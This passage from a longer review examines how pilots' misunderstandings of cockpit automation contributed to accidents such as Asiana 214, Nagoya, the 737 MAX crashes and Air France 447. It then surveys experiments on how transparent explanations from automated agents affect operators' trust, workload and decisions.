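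These machines are useful for monitoring, and measurements based on them helped predict which runs would fail. But they are small because they omit most of what an operator would want to know. A user can learn that an agent often edits after searching, but not what it will edit or why. Cho and colleagues also point out that the machines recover the observed sequences, not the process that generated them. To remove one-off digressions, the researchers usually delete any transition that occurs only once in the data. The MD-88 surprise depended on an unusual sequence of this kind, so a table built this way could omit the behavior the analyst was looking for.

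Engineers can also check the rules around a learned component without examining its inner workings. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this for an aircraft system that works with a pilot. It replaces the inner workings of each component with a formal contract specifying what the component guarantees, and checks requirements on how the system and the pilot interact. One test covers a pilot who does not respond to an alert about an unreliable sensor. The results hold only if the learned component satisfies its contract.

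Researchers in AI planning have used comparisons between models to produce explanations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes "model reconciliation", in which a system compares its own model of a task with the user's and explains the fewest differences needed for its plan to make sense to the user. This is close to Degani and Heymann's smallest model, except that it starts from what a particular person already believes. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account that also allows for the user to correct the system's false beliefs.

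It is hard to know what a user believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows the user's mental model, since people would find it cumbersome to describe it in full, so its method uses no explicit model of the user. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) reconciles information about the state of the task instead of modelling the recipient's beliefs, because nobody could verify an estimate of those beliefs. Rushby could guess what users believe because a plausible misunderstanding is enough to expose a weak design. But a system that tailors an explanation to one person has to be right about what that person believes, or it may leave out a fact they are missing.

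## What part has misunderstood automation played in accidents?

The crews in Rushby's two examples flew past their assigned altitudes but recovered. Accident investigators mostly study crews who did not, and they usually find several causes, so it is hard to decide how much a misunderstanding of the automation contributed.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The weather was clear and the crew were making a visual approach, in which pilots judge their descent largely by looking at the runway. An experienced captain who was new to the 777 was flying. The captain beside him was supervising him and had never supervised a trainee before. A third pilot was observing.

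The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). A controller told the crew to keep their speed at 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and they reached that point much too high. The trainee then tried to lose height. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports what two NTSB investigators learned about his reasoning.

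| What the trainee did | What he expected | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected Flight Level Change | Low thrust and a faster descent | Began to climb, because he had just set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle would resume control of the speed | Switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode that does not control speed |
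| Left the levers at idle | The autothrottle would at least keep a minimum safe speed | Nothing, because this protection does not work in HOLD |

The crew could have seen all of this. The main flight display highlighted the new mode for 10 seconds, but the instructor was busy with the flaps and the trainee had not announced his selection. At 500 feet the airspeed was exactly right, at 137 knots, so a quick glance would have been reassuring. But the airspeed was falling fast, the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Under the airline's rules, the crew should have abandoned the approach. Once the speed was too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the trainee at least 24. *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation, reports that the instructor said "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added thrust, too late for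 the aircraft to climb away.

All three pilots told investigators they believed the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held the approach speed, according to Cox, an NTSB investigator. The trainee had seen this protection work in a simulator. Informa Markets calls the rule paradoxical because an autothrottle that is completely disconnected will engage and add thrust if the speed gets too low, but one that is still connected and in HOLD will not.

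The unexpected climb prompted Wiener's second question, "Why is it doing that?", and the trainee disconnected the autopilot within moments. He did not question the change to HOLD, because the aircraft was doing what he wanted and he wrongly believed he knew the answer to "What will it do next?"

The trainee had probably been told that the autothrottle would not re-engage from HOLD. UPI (2013) reported that two classmates recalled an instructor warning them about this and saying it had happened to him. When asked, the trainee said he had not felt confident about the system and should have studied more. This fits Javaux's account of how pilots forget rare exceptions. The instructor thought Boeing's manual needed a more explicit warning, but Asiana never raised the matter with Boeing. Investigators found similar gaps in understanding among other Asiana pilots, and a member of the NTSB's board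 said that other 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood the same interaction, according to FlightGlobal.

#### What the investigators and the companies concluded

The NTSB named four failures as the probable cause: the crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor the speed well enough, and they were late to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity as a contributing factor and said Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described that complexity inadequately.

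Asiana put more of the blame on the design. It wanted a low-speed alert that sounded early enough for the crew to climb away, while Boeing cited "numerous cues" that the pilots could see and feel, AIN (2014) reported. Both companies had an interest in where the blame fell, though Asiana conceded that its pilots had failed to monitor their speed and altitude, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2014). The NTSB's view of the alert was closer to Asiana's. The existing alert was designed for cruising flight, and the NTSB thought one for the approach might need to allow for the aircraft's height and how quickly its engines respond.

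Weak manual flying may well have mattered as much as the misunderstanding. Pilots normally use trim to remove the force they feel on the control column, so that they can recognize a change in speed by the new force it produces. The trainee did not trim after disconnecting the autopilot, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed, and a few more pounds were hard to notice. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more hand-flying in training, the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

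Poor crew coordination and fatigue also contributed. The instructor took over some of the trainee's tasks, the trainee became more deferential than usual, and each believed the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. They were flying at an hour when they would normally have been asleep.

The Asiana crew could have avoided the accident without understanding the autothrottle. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off before a visual approach and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed to its speed mode and held 137 knots. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this, so the crew did not know about it.

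### Nagoya: a pilot and an autopilot working against each other

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600 flown by China Airlines crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarises the sequence, largely from a 1996 FAA review. One pilot accidentally pressed the switches that select go-around mode, so the engines gained power and the aircraft rose above its glideslope. The crew pushed the nose down to return to the glideslope, then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and commanding a climb.

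An airliner's tail has two surfaces that control pitch. The pilot's column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back, and the trim system moves the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of it. At Nagoya the pilots were pushing the nose down with the elevator while the autopilot was pushing it up with the stabiliser. When the crew finally tried to abandon the landing, the stabiliser setting and high engine power pitched the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

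The pilots could feel the aircraft resisting them. As Gawron explains in a companion report, they seem to have believed that they had completely disengaged go-around mode, so they had no reason to suspect that the autopilot was causing the resistance. They could not answer the question "What is it doing?" or Sarter and Woods's question about how the aircraft had got into the mode. The 737-300 pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had similar trouble getting out of approach mode.

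The design was also dangerous because a firm push on the controls made the autopilot trim harder the other way. Most people would expect the push to overrule the autopilot, or at least not to have the opposite effect. Crews had met this problem before Nagoya. In 1991 an Airbus A310 near Moscow went through several extreme swings in pitch after its pilot pushed against an autopilot that was flying a go-around. That crew regained control. The Nagoya accident helped prompt the FAA (1996) to study how crews interact with automated cockpits.

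The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 probably began with a simpler mode error. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead commanded 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. Gawron notes that the two settings looked very similar on the display. The pilots may have understood both modes but failed to notice which one was active.

### The 737 MAX: a system the crew did not know about

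The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down in certain conditions, so that the aircraft would handle like the previous version of the 737. Two of the aircraft crashed: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157.

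Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the crew's point of view. A sensor on the left side was giving a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, the warning for an imminent stall, and it kept shaking. Messages soon appeared showing that the left and right systems disagreed on airspeed, altitude and control feel, but the pilots had to work out which side was wrong.

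MCAS could operate only with the flaps up, so it had not yet activated. When the crew retracted the flaps, as they would on any flight, it began to push the nose down. The captain countered each of 21 activations with the thumb switches on his control column, which move the stabiliser, as MCAS does. He did not mention this to the first officer before handing over control. The first officer did not use the switches enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

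Nobody can know what the captain believed. He had asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, so he seems to have been thinking about the instruments, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of how much he was trimming. He could not have found the right answer to "Why is it doing that?" because the crew did not know that MCAS existed. They therefore also did not know:

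- that raising the flaps would allow it to operate, and lowering them would stop it
- that it depended on the sensor on one side of the aircraft
- that pulling back on the column would not stop it
- that it could act again after the pilot had corrected it

The manuals and training for the Lion Air crew did not explain MCAS, and no indicator showed when it was active. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing guidance among the contributing factors. They also found that a message meant to warn pilots when readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed did not work on this aircraft.

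#### The same action with two results

Barshi and colleagues' comparison of the machine with the pilot's mental model is most useful for the third item on the list. The 737 has a switch at the base of the control column that stops the electric trim if the pilot moves the column in the opposite direction. If a faulty autopilot trims the nose down, pulling back on the column stops the trim. But MCAS was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling back, so its designers disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active.

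| What is trimming the nose down | What happens to the trim when the pilot pulls back |
|---|---|
| The autopilot | It stops |
| MCAS | It continues |

A pilot who cannot tell which system is moving the stabiliser cannot predict what pulling back on the controls will do. Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could have noticed the conflict by comparing the two models, and then made pilots aware of it through an annunciation, an alert or training.

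#### What an explanation could not have repaired

MCAS had at least three problems. Pilots did not know about it, a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and it could move the stabiliser far enough, often enough, to overcome the pilot's efforts. Explaining MCAS to pilots would have addressed only the first. A pilot who understood it fully would still have faced a shaking column, false instrument readings and a system repeatedly pushing the nose down.

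By the time of the second crash, pilots had received information about MCAS. Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly" knew about it and about the procedure for disabling it. According to the Ethiopian investigation, the crew turned off the electric trim but could not then move the stabiliser enough with the hand-operated wheel, which is hard to turn at high speed. They turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. One crew's experience cannot show how much the information helped pilots in general, but knowledge alone was plainly not a sufficient safeguard. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and to limit how often and how strongly MCAS could act.

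Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the Ethiopian crew's performance. Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS and the faulty sensor data. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report had not fully examined how the crew managed the aircraft, including its speed. The NTSB also favoured a bird strike as the cause of the sensor failure, while the Ethiopian investigators favoured an electrical fault. The design and the crew's handling could both have mattered, because high speed made the trim wheel harder to turn.

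### Air France 447: guidance that came back at the wrong time

Most of the automation on Air France flight 447 had switched itself off before the aircraft crashed on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes for about a minute. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. All 228 people on board died.

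In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, said the pilots could see conflicting information. The flight director bars disappeared when the computers rejected the speed readings, but came back several times. The crew did not carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which included turning the flight directors off. When the bars returned, they could show a command to raise the nose, which is the opposite of what a pilot must do to recover from a stall.

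A stall warning had also sounded continuously for nearly a minute. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the system treated its angle-of-attack data as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could therefore restart the warning and seem to make things worse.

The crew never said the aircraft had stalled, and they told each other they did not understand what was happening. Wiener's first question, "What is it doing?", applied to the aircraft as much as to the automation, and they never answered it. The BEA thought the flight director bars might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up, but could not establish that he was following them. To ignore the bars, he would have had to know why they had disappeared and why their return did not mean their guidance was correct.

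Misunderstood automation is a weaker explanation here than at San Francisco or Nagoya. A failed sensor started the sequence of events, and inappropriate handling at high altitude caused the stall. *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* (Sharma and Ganuthula, 2026) lists the flight among accidents in which researchers have blamed startle and surprise, which can briefly impair a pilot's reasoning. Better knowledge of the flight director might still have helped if the pilot had been able to recall it.

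### What hindsight does to these accounts

Once people know how an event ended, they tend to overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone who reads about Asiana 214 already knows that HOLD is the word that matters. To the crew, it was one short label among several, and a normal one, because Flight Level Change can put the autothrottle in HOLD several times in an ordinary flight. Boeing is right that there were numerous cues, but we can't tell from that how many other crews would have noticed them in the same circumstances.

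Evidence from outside an accident can help check whether the pilots misunderstood the automation. The Asiana pilots' statements might be suspect, since a pilot who has crashed has reason to blame a confusing system. They are more believable because other 777 pilots had the same misunderstanding before the accident. For the Lion Air crew, there are only recordings, and Barshi and colleagues can only suggest what the captain may have been thinking.

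At least five changes might have prevented the crash of Asiana 214: a spoken announcement of the mode, a well-trimmed aircraft, an earlier alert, switching both flight directors off together, or a decision at 500 feet to go around. It would therefore be misleading to call the absence of any one of them the cause. Which factors investigators choose depends partly on their own practice. In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a group of regulators, companies and researchers convened by the FAA, reported that investigating agencies differ widely in the topics they cover and emphasise. It added that investigations are not designed to diagnose underlying influences such as an airline's culture or policies.

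### How common are such accidents?

Case studies show that mode confusion can contribute to a crash, but not how often it does. Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, examined 11 accidents in which the crew was wrong about the state of the system. Eight involved confusion about autothrottle modes. In the other three, crews confused about other automation flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. Because Silva and Hansman chose accidents that involved mode confusion, eight out of 11 is not an estimate of how common it is. It does suggest that the autothrottle deserves special attention, perhaps because a loss of speed is easy to miss until little time is left.

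Broader collections of accidents and reports give very different figures. A Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing. The 1996 FAA team, whose figures Gawron quotes, used accident and incident reports. Sharma and Ganuthula searched voluntary reports to a US safety database for words such as "startled" and "surprised".

| Analysis | What it counted | Result |
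|---|---|---|
| Flight Safety Foundation | Poor interaction with automation as a cause, 1984–1997 | 20% of 76 events |
| FAA team | Lack of mode awareness | 6% of reports |
| FAA team | Improper use of systems | 15% of reports |
| FAA team | Incorrect settings | 28% of reports |
| Sharma and Ganuthula | Words for startle or surprise from any cause, 2012–2022 | 6.8% of 38,655 reports |

These percentages measure different things. The 20% covers only the busiest part of a flight and includes crews who were unfamiliar with the automation as well as those who lost track of its mode. The FAA team thought its 6% was probably too low, because pilots cannot easily report something they were unaware of. An incorrect setting could result from a misunderstanding, a slip of the hand or a confusing panel. Sharma and Ganuthula's figure fell to 2.7% when they used a stricter list of words, and most of the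 reports may have had nothing to do with automation. Problems with the human-machine interface appeared in 10.5% of the startle reports and 9.2% of the others, a much smaller difference than for fatigue.

How large the problem appears depends on how it is categorized. Gawron reproduces a 1995 classification of automation problems cited in research, accident reports and other sources. Pilots' inadequate understanding accounts for 4% of the citations, automation that does not perform as pilots expect for 5%, and automation that obscures its own state for 6%. An analyst could reasonably put the Nagoya accident in any of these three categories.

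Du and colleagues (2025) searched accident databases for factors linked to automation surprises and combined them in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one factor depends on others. They describe a chain in which unexpected automation behaviour raises the crew's workload and may lead to further surprises. Such a model can suggest which factors tend to occur together, but if it is built only from accidents, it cannot show how often the same factors occur on flights that end safely.

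#### The flights that leave no record

No count of accidents alone can show that misunderstood automation adds to the risk. In Sarter and Woods's study, 13 of 20 pilots (65%) did not understand the autothrottle's behaviour during take-off. If 65% of all pilots had some such gap and it made no difference to safety, investigators would still find it in about 65% of the pilots who crash. To show that the gap adds to the risk, they would have to find it more often in crews who crash than in crews who meet the same situation and land safely.

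Airlines seldom collect evidence of pilots successfully reducing risks. The FAA's working group found that pilots do this frequently during normal operations, and that the aviation system is designed to rely on it, but it found very few sources of data on their successes. A pilot who expects altitude capture and prevents a loss of speed has nothing to report. Even a close call may leave little trace unless it is serious. A serious one involved a Boeing 757 at Manchester in June 1994. Altitude capture began soon after take-off, and the autothrottle reduced power while the flight director indicated that the nose should be higher. The speed fell towards the minimum for a safe climb before the crew lowered the nose.

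Automation surprises are far more common than accidents. The Dutch survey suggested that pilots each experience about three a year. At that rate, 10,000 pilots would report 30,000 a year, or about 15,000 separate events if both pilots in a crew reported every one. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents from all causes in about 40 million flights worldwide in 2024. Nearly all surprises therefore end without serious harm, but we can't tell from these figures how many crews understood the problem, how many disconnected the automation, or how many were never in danger.

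Automation has also prevented accidents, which a list of accidents does not show. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General said automation had contributed significantly to safety, but also cited Asiana 214 as a warning. The FAA's working group agreed that automation had helped, but also credited many other improvements, including training, procedures and better safety data, for aviation's good record. It found that mode confusion errors still occurred. In 2022 RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, again warned airlines about mode awareness, ten years after its first advisory.

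## Which explanations help an operator during use?

A display could have shown the Asiana pilots that their autothrottle was in HOLD, that it had entered HOLD because the trainee pulled the thrust levers to idle, and that it would now let the speed keep falling. Chen, Procci and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, built a model around the same three kinds of information in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They were writing about agents, which are computer systems or robots that pursue goals with some independence.

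### Three levels of transparency

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcome the agent predicts, the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is. The table applies the levels to a planner that recommends where an airliner should divert. The airport and messages are invented.

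| Level | Wiener's question | Situation awareness it supports | Sample message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Perceiving the facts | Divert to Northfield, runway 27, 80 miles away. |
| 2 | Why is it doing that? | Understanding them | Chosen for its long, dry runway. Crosswinds at both nearer airports exceed this aircraft's limit. |
| 3 | What will it do next? | Anticipating what comes next | Landing in 20 minutes with 45 minutes' fuel left. 85% chance of landing at the first attempt. The storm may arrive early. |

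The three levels match Wiener's questions only loosely, because an action the agent is about to take belongs to level 1, while level 3 is about how things will turn out. Endsley, the engineer whose theory of situation awareness supplied the levels, adds a question to Wiener's in the talk *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019): can the system handle the conditions ahead, or does the operator need to intervene?

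In Endsley's theory, people's understanding builds on what they have perceived, and their predictions build on both. However, a display can show a prediction without the reasoning behind it. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3.

They also did not expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. The aim is calibrated trust, which leads people to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An experiment can measure this only if it includes some wrong advice.

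### Advice that was wrong three times in eight

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran such an experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students directed uncrewed air, land and sea vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, an agent offered two plans, a top recommendation and a backup. In three out of eight missions, the backup was the better choice because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

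Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the basic plan. The next added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed projections and their uncertainty. For example, if the effect of fog on speed was unknown, a line of text could include this, and the matching wedge and vehicle icon became partly transparent.

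*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the results for the two fuller displays and the gains over the simplest one. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
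| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column weights the other two by how often the advice was right or wrong:

overall accuracy = 5/8 × right advice accepted + 3/8 × wrong advice rejected

Students who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Seeing reasons helped them with both right and wrong advice. Adding projections and uncertainty raised correct rejections of wrong advice by another 14 percentage points, but the two-point gain on right advice was not statistically significant. This may be because a note about what the agent did not know prompted students to compare the plan with the messages they had received.

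Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload as the display showed more information. In a later replication by Stowers and colleagues, the fullest display again produced the best decisions without adding to workload, but people took longer to respond, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews both experiments.

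The size of the benefit also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the agent were wrong only once in 20 missions, and students with the fullest display accepted and rejected advice at the same rates as before, they would be right 89% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who accepted everything. People would probably reject advice less often once they had seen how reliable it was. But explanations are unusually likely to help when an agent is wrong in three missions out of eight.

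### NASA's landing-site planner

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, reports a study of a NASA planner that ranks emergency landing sites by weather, runway, crosswind, terrain and other factors. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flying hours, played the role of a ground operator. In each of six scenarios, they had to divert six aircraft under time pressure.

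The simplest display named the recommended airport and runway and gave a few facts about them. A second version added the probability of landing on the first attempt, and a third added the reasons for that probability. Pilots could look up the weather reports and airport charts with every version. Sadler and colleagues class the probability as level 3 information ("what next") and the reasons as level 2 ("why"), so they added level 3 before level 2. Mercado's group had added level 2 first.

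Pilots trusted the simplest display least and the fullest display most. The published statistics imply that the choice of display explained about 29% of the variation in trust ratings that remained after allowing for differences between pilots. That is a large effect, but 12 pilots are too few to measure it precisely.

Showing the probability also led pilots to check less. They looked at the weather report or charts behind 62–65% of recommendations with the simplest display, but 28–44% with either of the fuller displays. When the planner had found a site with at least an 80% chance of success, pilots asked about other airports in 74% of cases with the simplest display and 38% once they saw the probability. When the best available site had only a 40–65% chance, they asked about three-quarters of the time with every display.

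Adding the reasons made almost no further difference to either kind of checking. The pilots seem to have relied on the number.

The paper's analysis does not support the claim, made in its abstract and conclusion, that transparency also increased agreement with the planner. Pilots followed 73% to 95% of the recommendations, depending on the display and the risk, and the effect of the display was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Because agreement was already so high and there were so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

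More agreement with the planner would have been hard to interpret anyway. The planner recommended the best available site for each aircraft by its own calculations, and the experiment had no independent standard for judging pilots who chose differently. Some of their choices may have been sensible, because pilots said in interviews that they cared whether an airport had facilities for their airline, which is not among the planner's main factors. The experiment therefore shows that giving pilots a probability can save them from checking good advice, but not whether they would still notice bad advice.

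The pilots' response to high risk suggests a gap in the explanations. They appeared to believe the planner's estimate that a landing was risky but not that it had found the best site, so they looked for a better one. To compare sites, they had to request an evaluation of each alternative. A short list of the next-best sites with their probabilities might have helped them decide faster than more detail about the recommended one.

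### Do the benefits hold across studies?

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments selected from 1,575 papers. The overall trend favoured transparency, which was most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised an agent and could step in. Only two studies found that transparency increased workload. Transparency improved situation awareness in some experiments and had no effect in others.

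The review reports the direction of each result but does not calculate an average effect. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without professional experience of the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. More than half of the experiments concerned military systems, often uncrewed aircraft or support for ground troops.

In one experiment described in the 2018 review, people monitored a simulated robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included the robot's projections as well as its reasons. The display accounted for about 6–7% of the variation in these scores (reported η² = .061 and .066) and about 10% of the variation in trust. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. An earlier study of the same kind of robot, *Agent Transparency for an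 Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found no significant difference between displays in situation awareness or workload.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have not settled whether transparency helps operators. Researchers cite Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, as evidence that transparency helps people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not prove that transparency has no effect. The average may be hard to estimate because the studies differ so much in what they call transparency and what they ask people to do.

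Newer work is more favourable, at least for choosing whether to follow advice. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), greater transparency helped people use an automated aid more accurately and improved their decision times and their ratings of workload, trust and usability. When a person's trust was inappropriate, the experiment also showed them a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve accuracy, with or without the fuller display. This suggests that giving people useful information to check helps more than reminding them to check. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tested a collision avoidance system for ships and found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

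### When transparency failed to help nuclear operators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides some of the most realistic evidence. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments concerned automation such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems, which control individual parts of the plant. The transparent version showed automatic activity beside the components on the operators' displays. It also added separate displays for closer monitoring, and messages about what the automation was doing. Across these experiments, crews with the transparent version responded faster to faults, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported lower workload.

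In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedure for starting the plant from cold. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, its upcoming actions, its past activity and any alerts, which is a lot of information by the standards of the three-level model. Yet crews with these displays did no better at achieving their goals, and their workload and situation awareness did not change. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

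Skraaning and Jamieson advised caution in assuming that what works for components will work for agents. However, the experiments also differed in where the information appeared. In the successful experiments, much of it appeared next to the equipment it described, so an operator looking at a valve could also see what the automation was doing to it. In the third, information about the agent had its own displays, and watching the agent may have left operators less time to watch the plant. The experiments cannot show whether the type of automation or the placement of the information explains the different results. A designer who wants to explain an agent would still do well to begin with the displays that operators already use.

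### How much can an operator take in?

Extra detail can cancel the benefit of a good explanation. The 2018 review describes RoboLeader, an agent that advised people guiding a convoy of vehicles. When it recommended a new route, one version gave no reason, another gave a reason such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of that information, such as one hour. People who had little information about the alternative route made better decisions and accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they were given the reason. Adding the age brought their performance back to about the level of those who had received no reason.

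People may not have known what to do with the extra detail. An hour-old report of fog, for example, could mean that the fog had cleared or spread. The sample message about a storm that "may arrive early" is similarly unclear because it leaves out how early and whether the landing would still be possible. The amount of reading is unlikely to be the problem, since the extra detail was only a few words long.

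In a second RoboLeader experiment, people had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer gave a clear benefit. The reasons even seemed to harm the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. Reasons appear to be most useful when they give operators information they do not already have. This fits another experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, in which a robot reported that it had detected an obstacle and was turning away from it. In one version, the robot added that it was turning to avoid a collision. The addition did not improve situation awareness, presumably because participants had already guessed the reason.

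Reading time also limits how long an explanation can be. At about four words a second, a typical speed for an adult, the level 1 message in the sample table takes two seconds to read, level 2 about four, and level 3 between five and six. All three together take about 11 seconds. That is acceptable when a pilot is choosing an airport with 20 minutes to go, but far too long for a glance at the mode annunciations. One of the NASA planner's risk statements used 20 words to express a 55% chance of landing successfully, and a pilot could have read "55%" much faster. Diagrams can also help, but only if the operator already knows the symbols.

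Another way to save reading time is to leave out the recommendation. *Deciphering automation transparency*, a 2025 experiment, separates extra information from advice on what to do, which earlier studies had usually combined. Advice might weaken people's sense that the decision is theirs and encourage automation bias, so information alone might serve them better. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) offers some support for this idea, since explanations that described the situation had a more positive effect on participants than explanations that prescribed an action.

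### Continuous display or answer on request?

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to present explanations: built into the main display, shown in a separate display, or available on request from the main display. It recommends choosing between them based on factors such as the system's complexity and the demands on the operator's attention.

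Few of the experiments compare these arrangements directly, but the results favour continuous display for anything the operator might not think to ask about. The NASA pilots could request evaluations and look up weather at any time, but they complained most often about the number of menus. They wanted local weather always displayed and the charts for the recommended airport shown with the recommendation, so that information they already had access to would take less effort to use.

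Reasons are better shown on request. In the NASA experiment, they took up space on every recommendation but had little influence on what pilots checked. A planner could show the site and the probability first and keep the reasons one button away. But busy operators might never press the button, even when the reasoning was flawed. A sensible compromise would be to show a reason automatically when it rests on an assumption that the operator may know to be false.

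### Before or after the system acts?

An explanation given before the system acts can still change the decision. Mercado's students and the NASA pilots got explanations while they could still choose another plan or airport. This may be one reason studies in which the system proposed an action show clearer benefits than studies in which people only watched. People with no decision to make have less use for an explanation, and researchers have fewer ways to measure its value.

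When automation is protecting an aircraft from a stall, there may not be time to ask the pilot for approval. In such cases the system can announce the action as it happens and keep the reason available for later. Endsley distinguishes transparency, which is part of the operator's display and works in real time, from explainability, which is separate from the system's actions and often looks back at why something happened. An explanation given afterward can improve the operator's mental model for the next flight, but it comes too late for the current decision.

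Timing matters most when control passes between the machine and the person. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, recommend clear signals of when and why control is changing hands, with ample warning before the automation withdraws. The most useful message may be a request for help. In experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues review, operators of an uncrewed aircraft received messages about which functions the aircraft could still perform and which it needed help with, such as a request to control its altitude and speed while it followed the flight path. These messages improved situation awareness and reduced workload. They also address Endsley's additional question about whether to intervene.

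### "What", "why" and "what next" taken separately

In all 17 experiments in the systematic review, each fuller display included everything in the simpler ones, so it is hard to attribute a benefit to any one kind of information. If people do best with all three levels, the last addition may have helped by itself, or only because the earlier ones made it understandable.

"What" information is the least tested, because most experiments gave it to all participants as a baseline. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from the nuclear crews, who performed better when their displays showed automation activity that had previously been hidden.

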